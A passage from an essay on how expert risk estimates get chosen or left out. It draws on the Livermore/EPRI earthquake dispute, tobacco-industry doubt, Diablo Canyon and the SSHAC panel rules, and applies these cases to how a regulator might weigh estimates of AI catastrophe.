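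Much of the later argument concerned the fifth ground-motion expert, known in the documents only by number. He had built his model by combining Californian relationships between the felt intensity of an earthquake and measured shaking with relationships from eastern North America describing how intensity fades with distance. A consultancy called Risk Engineering objected that the Californian relationships might not hold in the east, where earthquakes differ in frequency content and duration, and that combining the two sets biased the result. It also compared the experts' models with recordings of the 1988 Saguenay earthquake in Quebec. No model fitted the recordings at every distance between 40 and 200 kilometres, but expert 5's was generally inconsistent with them. The consultancy recommended removing him from the calculations, according to *Jack Benjamin and Associates Summary Issues* (1992),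 part of a US Department of Energy (DOE) standard on earthquake hazard.

DOE also compared the studies' median estimates of how often shaking would exceed a peak ground acceleration of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. The table gives Livermore's estimate divided by EPRI's at the median site, as reported in DOE's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992).

| Sites | With expert 5 | Without expert 5 |
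|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| Rock sites | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Soil sites | 1.68 | 1.24 |

By this measure, one expert out of 16 accounted for nearly the whole gap at the typical site. But a few extreme calculations by other experts also raised the means. At DOE's Savannah River Site in South Carolina, Livermore's mean came from 2,750 hazard curves, of which the highest 21 supplied about half the mean and the single highest supplied 13%. That curve implied a 1 in 7.6 chance every year of shaking above 0.25g, in a region with no history of anything like that. DOE notes that one seismicity expert had allowed for earthquakes above magnitude 5 near Charleston as often as every 20 days or as rarely as every 2,290 years.

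Risk Engineering had a stake in the result because it had worked under contract to Westinghouse Savannah River Company and Martin-Marietta Energy Systems, which ran sites for the department and had an obvious reason to prefer lower figures. But it also recommended dropping one of EPRI's teams at Savannah River because that team's input did not fully account for past earthquakes nearby. A critic who only wanted a low answer would have had no reason to suggest this, since removing the team would have raised EPRI's estimate.

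### Out, in and out again

The department needed a rule for using both studies at its own eastern facilities. An early draft of its standard left expert 5 out. The next draft, dated 19 March 1992, put him back, even though it discussed several studies that justified leaving him out. The stated reason was that including him gave the results "a conservative bias". A joint programme was expected to settle the differences between the studies within two years. If the new figures came out high, engineers who had already planned for strong shaking would be less likely to have to redo their assessments.

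In a comment labelled OR-1, which DOE (1992) published with the standard, one reviewer objected that including expert 5 raised the peak acceleration by about 25 to 40%. The reviewer wrote that engineers already added a little caution at each later step, and that these additions together could double or triple the final demands on a building. The reviewer wanted unbiased inputs, and then a test of whether changing them changed the conclusions.

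The document doesn't name the person who objected, but all the comments, including this objection, came from the department's own organisations. DOE arranged them by the organisations' abbreviations. AL stands for the Albuquerque Field Office, so OR very probably stands for Oak Ridge, the department's site in Tennessee. DOE's reply groups the objection with two other comments that questioned the use of expert 5.

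The draft also had a provision that deserves more suspicion than expert 5 does. If the assessments showed that an existing facility needed major upgrades, its engineers were also to calculate the acceleration without his model. His model would therefore come under question only when acting on it was expensive. Another commenter told DOE that changing the method in this way would leave the guidelines open to critical questioning. An estimate's credibility can't depend on the cost of acting on it. A regulator who wants a safety margin can add one openly to the result, so that everyone can see its size and argue about it.

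The final standard did roughly that, following steps set out in DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992). Engineers were to take the median results of both studies, with expert 5 left out of Livermore's, and read off the acceleration each gave for a chosen yearly probability. They then took the geometric mean of the two accelerations and multiplied it by 1.80, or by 1.65 for the rarest earthquakes, to allow for uncertainty. In deriving those multipliers, DOE disregarded the tails of both studies, below the 15th percentile and above the 85th, so it excluded low values as well as high ones.

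By then expert 5 had changed his own model. Livermore was revising its study of Savannah River, and the draft results were closer to the old figures that excluded him than to the old figures that included him. DOE gave this as its main reason for leaving him out. The evidence was weaker than it looked because, as DOE acknowledged, his change of model made little difference at Savannah River, where the soil is deep. His original model had mattered most at rock sites, so DOE was judging him largely on a site where his model mattered less.

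In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, this time by interview instead of questionnaire. Sobel reports that the mean hazard at 0.2g fell by a factor of 5 to 30. The seismicity experts' new answers alone reduced it by a factor of 5, although their preferred values hardly changed. The uncertainty around those values shrank, because the old questionnaire had inflated it by asking for the intercept and slope of a line instead of for numbers of earthquakes. The National Research Council concluded that the way Livermore had drawn out its experts' views had caused most of the original gap. The dispute led the sponsors to commission new rules for using expert panels. The department cancelled its standard in October 2001.

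This was a dispute over an outlier, and no one showed that expert 5, Livermore, the industry or the department acted in bad faith. Expert 5 was willing to revise his model, as one would expect of a sincere expert. The officials who restored him did choose an estimate for its effect on the answer, but they said so in writing, which allowed a colleague to object.

### Manufactured doubt

Interested parties have more often done the opposite, raising doubt about a danger in order to delay action. The best-documented case is tobacco, because lawsuits and leaks made public millions of pages of the companies' internal papers. Oreskes and Conway (2010) tell much of the story in *Merchants of Doubt*.

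In December 1953, after experiments had shown that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. Within weeks they announced a research committee on smoking and health. In 1954 the committee sent doctors and journalists a booklet of statements by 36 scientists who questioned the link between smoking and disease. Many of these scientists may have meant what they said, but the industry had collected their statements and left out the far stronger evidence for the link.

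The companies also paid for new research. Between 1979 and 1985, R. J. Reynolds spent about $45 million on medical research, much of it into causes of disease other than smoking. Some of the work was excellent, and one recipient, Stanley Prusiner, later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, the misfolded proteins behind some brain diseases. Good research on other causes still helped a company that wanted to argue in court that illness has many causes.

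An executive at Brown & Williamson described the tobacco industry's aim in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product". The industry needed only enough apparent disagreement to make officials and smokers wait, even if nobody was persuaded that smoking was safe. A low estimate has the same effect when a regulator has to prove danger.

In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. Her evidence included internal documents in which company staff acknowledged health risks that the companies publicly denied. Evidence of this kind distinguishes strategic doubt from sincere doubt, and nobody has produced similar evidence in the earthquake case.

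### How true results can mislead

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2020) built a mathematical model of these tactics in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. In the model, scientists choose between two actions. One is known to succeed half the time. The other succeeds slightly more often, but nobody knows this at the start. In each round, the scientists who favour the uncertain action test it a fixed number of times and share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

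The model also includes policymakers, who run no tests but learn from some of the scientists, and a propagandist who wants the policymakers to believe that the uncertain action is worse. The propagandist never invents data. It can run its own tests and publish only the disappointing results, or spend nothing on research and pass on the disappointing results of independent scientists. The policymakers treat what it sends like any other evidence.

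Both tactics can make policymakers confident that the better action is the worse one, even though the scientists usually settle on the better one. The danger is greatest when the real difference between the actions is small, each study collects little data, and policymakers hear from few independent scientists.

Small studies help the propagandist because they are more likely to mislead by chance. Suppose the better action succeeds 55% of the time and the propagandist can run 1,000 trials. In the table, a study is misleading if it has more failures than successes.

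| How the propagandist divides 1,000 trials | Chance that a study misleads | Expected number of misleading studies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 studies of 10 trials | 26% | 26 |
| 10 studies of 100 trials | 13% | 1.3 |
| 1 study of 1,000 trials | 0.07% | 0.0007 |

Together, the 100 small studies would contain about 100 more successes than failures, but the 26 misleading ones would contain about 79 more failures than successes. A policymaker who saw only those 26 would draw the wrong conclusion from genuine data. A policymaker who also saw 1,000 trials by independent scientists would still favor the right conclusion, but with only about a fifth of the net evidence those trials provide alone.

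Weatherall and colleagues found that journalists who try to be fair by reporting results from both sides can have a similar effect without intending to, because they give rare misleading results as much space as common accurate ones. A regulator who appoints equal numbers of optimists and pessimists to a panel, regardless of how common each view is in the field, risks the same distortion.

In the model, policymakers are easy to fool because they never learn to discount a source that always reports bad news. Real officials can ask who paid for a study and how many others the funder ran. The tobacco companies partly avoided this scrutiny by quoting independent scientists, which is why passing on other people's results is harder to counter than funding research.

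### Who would gain in AI

A high estimate of AI risk helps anyone who wants a release delayed or refused, such as campaigners for a pause or a competitor of the company seeking approval. Research groups that depend on donors worried about catastrophe benefit less directly, because their funding might shrink if the estimates fell. Low estimates help the developer seeking approval, its investors and governments that fear falling behind. A large developer may want low estimates for its own next model but high ones for AI in general, if those lead to rules that small rivals can't afford to follow.

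People on each side have accused the other of acting on such interests. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. The same month, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI risk, was funding an organisation that placed AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. That resembles promoting sincere experts, and it is not evidence that the advisers misreported their views. Companies also pay for advice to governments.

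The clearest example of doubtful reassurance also comes from 2023, when the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told an inquiry by Britain's House of Lords that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, which is that people can't see how AI models reach their conclusions. Researchers working on that problem disagreed, and it remains only partly solved. The firm had large investments in AI companies, but this doesn't show that it knew its claim was wrong, and the claim didn't include a probability of catastrophe.

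A milder version of the same concern applies to the national security survey and the 2026 summit survey. A campaign group supported the first, and the summit's organisers chose whom to invite, but neither fact suggests that respondents lied.

The best-known extreme estimates look sincere. Yampolskiy was writing about the difficulty of controlling advanced AI more than a decade ago, long before any regulator could have used his 99%. LeCun has dismissed the danger for years, including while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta had a commercial interest in that view, but he could still have held it sincerely. The two men's consistency is evidence against exaggeration, though it doesn't make either estimate right.

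Interested parties have more room to select among test results than among personal estimates. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one attempt out of ten. A test with ten attempts would miss this behavior 35% of the time, so a developer that ran ten such tests could expect three or four clean results to publish. A test with 100 attempts would miss it about once in 38,000 times. A campaigner could select in the other direction by publishing the one alarming run out of hundreds. That run would be evidence that the model can behave dangerously, but it would mislead readers about how often it does.

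There appears to be no documented case of anyone planting an estimate of AI catastrophe to change a regulator's decision in either direction. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Regulators have rarely, if ever, approved or refused an AI system by comparing such estimates with a numerical limit, so there has been little to gain by planting one. Secret attempts would also take time to surface. For example, the first large leak of tobacco company documents came in 1994, forty years after the industry sent out its booklet.

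## Leaving dissenting estimates out

A regulator can check an estimate that a party adds, but may not know that a missing one exists. Under the worst-case rule, a developer wins approval if E's 1 in 100 never reaches the panel. Estimates can also be left out unintentionally.

### How an estimate goes missing

| What happens | Who controls it | What an outsider could detect |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser doesn't invite the author | The organiser | The omission, if the organiser publishes the guest list or the rule for choosing guests |
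| The author declines | The author | The response rate, but not what the missing people think |
| The question leaves no room for the author's view | Whoever writes the question | The problem itself, from the published questionnaire |
| An analyst discards the estimate or gives it almost no weight | The analyst | The decision, if the analyst publishes every input and weight |
| The estimate stays confidential | The author, or an employer or client who can forbid publication | Usually nothing |

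The Department of Energy published officials' decision to drop expert 5 from the Livermore earthquake results, along with the reasons, so outsiders know about it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face could also see which conferences AI Impacts had used to find researchers for its 2023 survey. She complained to Scientific American that the group had left out two leading conferences on AI and ethics.

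Confidential estimates are much harder to trace. The figures from the 2026 summit cover only the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, but readers know that the organisers asked for consent. If an employee privately puts a product's risk at 1 in 100 and keeps quiet to protect their job, readers have no way to know that the estimate exists.

### Thomas Dietterich's refusal

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to the 2023 survey, including Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He read the questions and declined to answer. He objected to the assumption that someone will build high-level machine intelligence, and he told Scientific American that the survey focused on how much people should worry instead of on careful risk analysis. Respondents did not have to support their predictions, and he doubted that most of them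 had analysed the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that this deserves "at least one survey", though not to the exclusion of other work. Some critics suspected that funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival, had influenced the questions. Grace answered that she had written about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. Her team had also invited more people, from more conferences, than in its earlier surveys.

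Dietterich's complaint about assuming that high-level machine intelligence will arrive applies to only some of the questions. The median of 5% came from a question about future AI advances in general, and someone who thinks such intelligence will never arrive could have answered it with zero. His complaint about unsupported guesses applies to every question, and the survey had no way to count it. A questionnaire that let people reject a question and say why would at least have recorded that he disagreed.

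Inviting more people to a survey doesn't show whether those who don't respond think differently. About 15% of the invited researchers responded, and their median estimate of 5% suggests that about half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or higher. That half makes up about 7.5% of everyone invited. The share of all invited researchers who put the risk at 5% or higher could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on what the 85% who didn't respond believe.

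Surveyors can test for non-response bias by comparing respondents with non-respondents on facts known about both, such as seniority or country, or by comparing people who answered at once with those who needed reminders. Neither comparison measures the missing opinions, because two researchers with similar careers may disagree completely. A better test is to pick some non-respondents at random and pay them enough to answer one short question.

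Without such a test, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually respond to strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspects that surveys like this attract junior researchers and people keen to be heard, but they could be optimists or pessimists.

Nobody knows what number Dietterich would have given. Even a zero would have left the survey's median almost unchanged, but it could have mattered to a regulator who is allowed to ban a system only if every estimate exceeds the limit.

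### How a sponsor can shift a field without corrupting anyone

A view can also become rare because nobody pays for the research that supports it. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, trace this process for the heart drugs described earlier. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which takes years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which takes days or weeks.

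Drug companies funded the quicker method and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth had used the same methods before the companies paid him, so he could honestly say the money had not changed his mind. Researchers without industry funding gradually adopted the quicker method too. By the time a large trial revealed the danger in 1989, the drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people.

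Holman and Bruner then built a model to check that a sponsor could have this effect even if money never influenced anyone's judgement.

1. Twenty researchers compare a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time.
2. Each researcher has a method that makes either option look somewhat better or worse than it is. These distortions are random and average out to zero.
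3. In each round, researchers test whichever option they think is better. They share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%.
5. Now and then a researcher leaves. The newcomer copies someone else's method, and is more likely to copy a researcher who runs many trials.

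If all the researchers use the same method, the company can't select among them by method, so its funding has no effect. The more their methods vary, the fewer researchers end up favouring the better option. The company's funding reduces that number further, and adding a hundred extra trials per round reduces it more than adding twenty.

Variety in methods helps the company. By a rough calculation, if the drug's apparent success rate varies between methods with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 27% of researchers exceed 48% and qualify for funding. With a standard deviation of 1 point, only about 0.14% do. Suppose five of the 20 researchers qualify, everyone runs 75 trials a round, and the company pays each of the five to run another 100. Those five then run about 44% of all the trials and train the same share of the newcomers.

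Public funding can make this worse. In the model, a public agency that rewards productive researchers gives more money to those the company has already made productive. The agency does much better if it ignores the trials the company paid for.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no company could know in advance how often each researcher's method will favour its product. In their model, the company has to learn this by trial and error from the results of the researchers it funds. They expected this to weaken the company's influence, but the company could still disrupt the scientific consensus and, when methods varied a lot, move the field to the wrong conclusion. Adding a second funder that chose researchers at random made this harder. They suggest exploring lotteries among research proposals that have passed a quality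 check, but want more modelling before anyone adopts them.

Checking each study's quality would not reveal this kind of selection. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews of clinical research which found that industry-funded studies favour their sponsors more often than independent studies do, even though their methods are at least as good. Both models are simplified and show only that selection alone could produce such a pattern. An AI developer could fund researchers whose methods tend to give low estimates, and a donor worried about catastrophe could fund those whose methods tend to give high ones. A regulator who then chose assessors at random from the field would get a panel that reflected the funders' choices.

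### Peter Bird and the Diablo Canyon plant

An estimate can also be left out after its author has presented it. Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) runs the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2012 it sponsored a workshop, run by the firm Lettis Consultants International, on the plant's earthquake hazard. Peter Bird, a geophysicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, presented estimates of how fast the crust in the region is sliding sideways and how fast it is compressing. The estimates came from computer models he had prepared for state and national earthquake forecasts.

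PG&E finished its own hazard model in 2015. In 2023 San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a group that later petitioned for the plant's closure, hired Bird to testify before California's utilities regulator. In *Opening Testimony of Dr. Peter Bird* (2023), he said the 2015 report summarised his model and discussed satellite measurements of the crust's movement, but he found no evidence that PG&E's team had used either in its calculations. He said the team had chosen each fault's speed separately, without checking that the speeds were consistent with the measured movement. He also said it had estimated how often earthquakes occur on unknown faults from a few decades of small tremors, which tends to understate the long-term rate.

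Bird's third complaint was that the team had left out a shallow thrust fault that moves about 1 millimetre a year beneath the plant. On a thrust fault, one block of crust rides up over another. He thinks the plant stands on the upper block, where the shaking can be extreme.

Other geologists had proposed similar faults before 2015. By Bird's account, PG&E had concluded that one proposal had no "reasonable technical basis" and that its own model already captured the essentials of another. Bird calls the second conclusion misleading, because the proposed fault slopes more gently, comes closer to the plant and would move faster than anything in PG&E's model. A seismic survey in 2012 could have helped settle the question, but it produced no images of the rock at the depth needed.

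The two sides' estimates differ by a factor of 50. In 2018 PG&E put the chance of an earthquake damaging a reactor core at about 1 in 36,000 a year, while Bird puts it at about 1 in 715. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notice, Bird starts from the January 2024 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, which moved a fault by an average of 2 metres. He considers the hills beside Diablo Canyon similar and estimates that the faults there slip by 2.8 millimetres a year, which adds up to 2 metres in about 715 years. He uses the same figure for core damage as for the earthquake, so in effect he assumes that every such earthquake would damage a core. Someone could accept his estimate of how often these earthquakes happen and still reject that assumption.

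In his opening testimony, Bird (2024) calculates a 2.8% chance of core damage over a 20-year extension of the plant's licence. PG&E's figure implies about 0.06%.

In March 2024 Mothers for Peace and two other groups asked the NRC to close the plant immediately. *Seismic Showdown Coming at Diablo Canyon*, by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, reports that a review board initially thought the petition contained no significant new information but let Bird present his case that July. The NRC's staff later proposed a decision that Bird called incomplete and illogical, according to San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace's *Top Seismologist Urges Immediate Shutdown of Diablo Canyon Nuclear Reactor* (2025). Beyond Nuclear's *DIABLO ZOMBIES?!* reports that the commission rejected the groups' appeal in July 2025.

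A state safety committee also concluded that the plant needed no earthquake upgrades. Bird complained that the committee had relied completely on PG&E's own peer review and had not addressed his estimates on their merits. The committee later asked him for a report, which he delivered in October 2024 as *High Seismic Hazard and Risk at Diablo Canyon Power Plant*. PG&E had reassessed the hazard in early 2024 because state law required it to. PG&E (2025) maintains that this reassessment fully met the law's requirements, but that does not directly answer Bird. Two of the nine contributors named in PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Updated Seismic Assessment* (2024) worked for Lettis, the firm that had run the 2012 workshop.

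PG&E included Bird in its workshop, and the NRC's board and the state committee both heard him after that. The dispute is about whether his estimates deserved more weight in the calculations. Both sides have interests, since opponents of the plant retained Bird and PG&E wants to keep it running. However, Bird had presented his estimates of compression in 2012, years before Mothers for Peace hired him.

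PG&E calculated the effect of another disputed estimate. A state review panel, the IPRP, wanted a higher slip rate for a different fault near the plant. According to IPRP (2026), PG&E included the higher rate in a sensitivity analysis and reported that the expected shaking rose by 3% from its 2015 model to its 2024 model. A similar calculation with Bird's thrust fault would show how much of the fiftyfold gap comes from the fault and how much from his assumption about core damage. PG&E could publish the result while maintaining that the fault probably doesn't exist.

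### When leaving out dissent might be legitimate

No regulator can give weight to every objection, and some objections are harmful. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, try to identify which. They begin with a think tank that offered scientists $10,000 for results contradicting a major report on climate change. The offer seems wrong, but they don't think this is simply because the think tank wanted a particular result or had a political motive. Scientists often hope for a particular result, people who want money or fame can still do good research, and motives are hard to prove.

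They propose a test based on the costs of error instead. Dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to science if all four of these conditions hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks an established scientific standard.
- The research protects producers from false alarms at the expense of the public's safety.
- The costs of a false alarm and of a missed danger fall mostly on different people.

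One of Biddle and Leuschner's examples is bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen. In one review, 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harm, but no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which broke a written toxicology standard. Biddle and Leuschner argue that such dissent slows science, because researchers have to keep answering the same bad objections and may understate their conclusions for fear of attack.

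Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann disagree. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* they accept that some dissent confuses the public and delays sound policy, but call targeting it "both misguided and dangerous". Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* sets out their later objections to the four conditions. One is that the conditions miss two of the clearest cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that vaccines are safe, do great harm, but their claims threaten drug companies' profits instead of protecting them. Another is that scientists often disagree about whether someone has broken a standard. One group may discard as noise the data that another considers the most important evidence.

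The argument for excluding dissent needs three premises: that some dissent does more harm than good, that someone can reliably identify it during the dispute, and that suppressing it does less damage than tolerating it. Biddle and Leuschner defend the first premise against the traditional view that dissent always benefits science, and they offer their conditions in support of the second, but they don't propose suppressing anyone. De Melo-Martín and Intemann accept that dissent can do harm but reject the second and third premises.

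On the invented panel, Biddle and Leuschner's test could justify leaving out only low estimates. A low estimate based on substandard work could meet all four conditions, because it protects the developer from a wrongful refusal while exposing the public to the risk of catastrophe. E's estimate cannot meet the third condition, because the developer would bear most of the harm if it were wrong. A developer therefore could not use the test to remove E, however poor E's methods were. The regulator might still have good reason to reject them, but would need a different argument. The test is also hard to apply to AI catastrophe because there are few established standards for assessors to break.

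Miller tries to save the idea with broader conditions. He considers dissent inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, spreads the risks of error unfairly, or sets standards of evidence that make some results unattainable. In his example of the last, a researcher found that nearly all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified maize had died after eight days, then stopped recording after seven days in the next experiment and declared the maize safe.

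The fairness condition is hard to apply when people disagree about the risk itself. Mainstream doctors thought it unfair to leave AIDS patients untreated, while people who denied that HIV causes AIDS thought the treatment itself was making patients ill. Miller would settle such cases by adopting whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. A regulator facing E's estimate has the same problem, because it can't decide whether a release imposes an unfair risk on the public without knowing roughly how large that risk is.

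A regulator can also reject an estimate without hiding it. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* describes proposals for expert committees to publish minority reports, or dissenting opinions like those of US Supreme Court judges. E could then explain the 1 in 100 estimate in a published document, even if the regulator gave it no weight. Only committee members can write minority reports, so the reports would not help people the organiser never invited.

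## Technical defensibility as the test for admission

An organiser who has to justify every exclusion could simply exclude nobody. The philosopher Martin Peterson came close to recommending this in 2007 with his ecumenical principle, which requires anyone making a precautionary judgement to consider all expert views, not only those of the most prominent or influential experts. Under the principle, a decision-maker must believe a claim if every expert believes it, may believe it if some do, and must not believe it if none do. Peterson used beliefs instead of probabilities because he thought that combining the experts' numbers would make their opinions look more precise than they are. A credal set avoids this concern because it doesn't reduce those numbers to a single probability.

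On the invented panel, a regulator who followed the principle would have to count E's estimate of 1 in 100, however unusual it was, without E having to explain it. The worst-case rule would then require the regulator to refuse.

### Who counts as an expert

Peterson's principle does not specify who counts as an expert. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI leads to "doom", which they define differently. Yampolskiy and LeCun are again at the extremes. Between them are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%), but also Elon Musk (10% to 30%) and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum (10%). Someone would have to decide whether running an AI company, or writing about AI for years, makes a person an expert on catastrophe.

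If estimates for a single release were spread as widely, some would fall above and some below almost any tolerance limit, and the decision would always go against whoever had the burden of proof.

A formal process for selecting experts does not settle whose estimates should count. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their 272 experts specialise in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. A regulator cannot require experience of an AI catastrophe either, because nobody has any. The alternative is to give less weight to who the experts are and more to whether they can defend their estimates. American nuclear regulators have developed this approach further than anyone else.

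### How a hazard study works

After the Livermore and EPRI earthquake studies disagreed, their funders set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its guidelines in 1997. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues summarise the committee's reasoning in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998). They concluded that earthquake studies usually disagreed because of how their organisers had used the experts, not because of the science. Experts had met too little and had often not known whether to argue for their own models or judge everyone's.

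The current rules are in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, published in 2018. A full study goes roughly as follows.

1. The sponsor, usually the owner of the plant, pays for the study, states what it must deliver and appoints a project manager. After that, the sponsor may watch but not intervene.
2. A team of evaluators collects all the data, models and methods that might matter. At a first workshop, resource experts describe the data and its limits without arguing for an interpretation.
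3. At a second workshop, proponents argue for particular models, and the evaluators challenge their assumptions. Proponents have no say in how much weight a model gets.
4. The evaluators then become integrators. They choose models or build new ones, give each a weight, and write down why they left others out.
5. At a third workshop, the team sees which parts of its draft affect the result most and defends the draft before a peer review panel.
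6. The team revises its work and documents it in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculations. The panel, which has followed the study from the start, then writes a letter stating whether the team kept to the process and justified its technical decisions.

The integrators produce a probability distribution that should cover the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the range runs from the lowest defensible value to the highest, and the body is the shape of the distribution in between. Because integrators can build new models, the range may include values that no proponent put forward.

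A team member may act as a proponent for their own model during one session, provided everyone present knows, and then return to being impartial. The NRC reports that some people who did this pointed out weaknesses in their own models, and a few suggested dropping them.

The NRC also tries to stop evaluators from working backwards from the answer they want. Analysts need early calculations to learn which questions matter, but they show the team only relative figures, such as each level of shaking divided by the level in a reference case. An evaluator can then see that one model doubles the hazard without knowing whether the doubled figure would rule out the sponsor's reactor design. An AI regulator could copy this by not telling assessors the tolerance limit.

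The committee originally wanted the distribution that the whole informed technical community would produce if it did the study itself. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, point out that this community is hypothetical, because "informed" means having the same data and going through the same discussions as the evaluators. By 2018 the NRC's wording had changed from what the community would think to what someone can defend. These standards can give different results when a view has good arguments but few supporters.

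### Removing an estimate instead of shrinking it

The NRC tells integrators to leave out any interpretation they judge not credible, rather than keep it with a very small weight to look inclusive. It reasons that a token weight corrupts an exercise meant to state what the evaluators think the evidence supports, complicates the calculations for no benefit, and may change the hazard result in unintended ways.

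The invented panel shows how large that unintended effect can be. Suppose the regulator finds E's estimate indefensible but gives it a 1% weight out of courtesy and divides the rest equally among A to D. That 1% is just enough to push a linear pool over the limit and change the decision from acceptance to refusal.

The rule requires the regulator to give E's estimate real weight if it is defensible, and to publish the reasons for leaving it out if it is not. A to D must pass the same test, so A must defend 1 in 1,000,000 as thoroughly as E defends 1 in 100.

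Evaluators should not treat this as a reason to exclude many estimates. The NRC warns that teams may produce ranges that are too narrow, partly because people underestimate their own uncertainty and partly because they rely on published models, which may not cover every reasonable possibility.

### When one expert stands alone

Budnitz and colleagues define an "outlier expert" as one whose interpretation is far from everyone else's and who cannot support it with data or reasoning that the other experts consider solid. So if A to D examined E's model and found it sound, E would not be an outlier expert, even if they still preferred their own numbers.

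Their example comes from an earlier earthquake study, in which one expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, would occur throughout the north-eastern United States. If the other four experts on a panel of five thought such earthquakes practically impossible, weighting all five equally would give a probability of 20%. Common sense suggests giving this expert less weight, but whoever combines the opinions would then seem to be imposing a personal judgement on the panel.

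Budnitz and colleagues avoid this by treating the panel as a sample of a wider community. The person in charge asks all five members, including the lone expert, who else in the field would agree with that expert. If they all accept that only one seismicity expert in a hundred would, the lone expert's weight falls from one in five to one in a hundred, and the probability falls from 20% to 1%. Budnitz and colleagues think that experts who will never agree on the science can often agree on how opinion in their field divides.

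The adjustment can also raise a panellist's weight. If 30 of every 100 specialists share a view that only one of five panellists holds, that panellist's weight should go from 20% to 30%.

Reducing E's weight to one in a hundred would not change the verdict, because that is the same 1% as above and the linear pool stays over the limit. E would have to be alone among at least 126 specialists before the pool fell within the limit. Under the worst-case rule, no such reduction would help, because E's number would still be the highest. Budnitz and colleagues allow the person in charge to remove an expert completely, but only under "carefully controlled circumstances".

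Counting supporters brings back the question that Peterson left open, because the result depends on which community the panel has in mind. E might have the support of one in a hundred machine-learning researchers but one in three safety researchers. The National Research Council's review panel wrote in the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* on the guidelines that it was not sure experts could judge the views of their whole community on every relevant issue. A panel on AI would have to guess at those views, because 85% of the researchers invited to the largest survey did not answer.

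The second condition has a weakness too, because the people who judge E's reasons are the people who disagree with E. If A to D have all overlooked the same flaw in the system, they may reject E's correct argument, and E's estimate would lose most of its weight because E noticed the flaw first. As partial protection, Budnitz and colleagues recommend that nobody treat an argument as understood until each listener, including those who disagree, can explain it back to the person who made it. They also want panels to judge interpretations on their technical merits instead of arguing about individual experts, as officials had argued about expert 5. Panel members could still understand an argument and give it too little weight.

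### Whether anyone can tell that it worked

The NRC says that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the full range of defensible views, and that nobody would need the process if such a test existed. Hanks and colleagues looked back over twelve years of studies and found no agreed measure either. They call representing a whole community through a few experts an "unproven goal".

According to the NRC, confidence comes from following the process and from the peer review panel's endorsement. These are reasonable evidence that a team considered the known models and gave reasons for its choices, but much weaker evidence that the result is right. In the most elaborate kind of study, Level 4, several evaluators or teams produce separate distributions. If these agree, the result probably doesn't depend on who did the work. However, the evaluators attend the same workshops and hear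 the same proponents, so they could still share a mistake.

The workshops may encourage shared mistakes. In older methods, organisers kept experts apart so that their judgements would be independent. SSHAC brings them together because weighting their judgements equally makes sense only if the experts are equally well informed and depend on one another to a similar degree. To limit groupthink, the NRC recommends inviting people who developed controversial models and choosing evaluators from different organisations. It also claims that the most effective remedy for bias is to tell experts about it. That seems optimistic, since experts who hear that people are overconfident may assume that they themselves are not.

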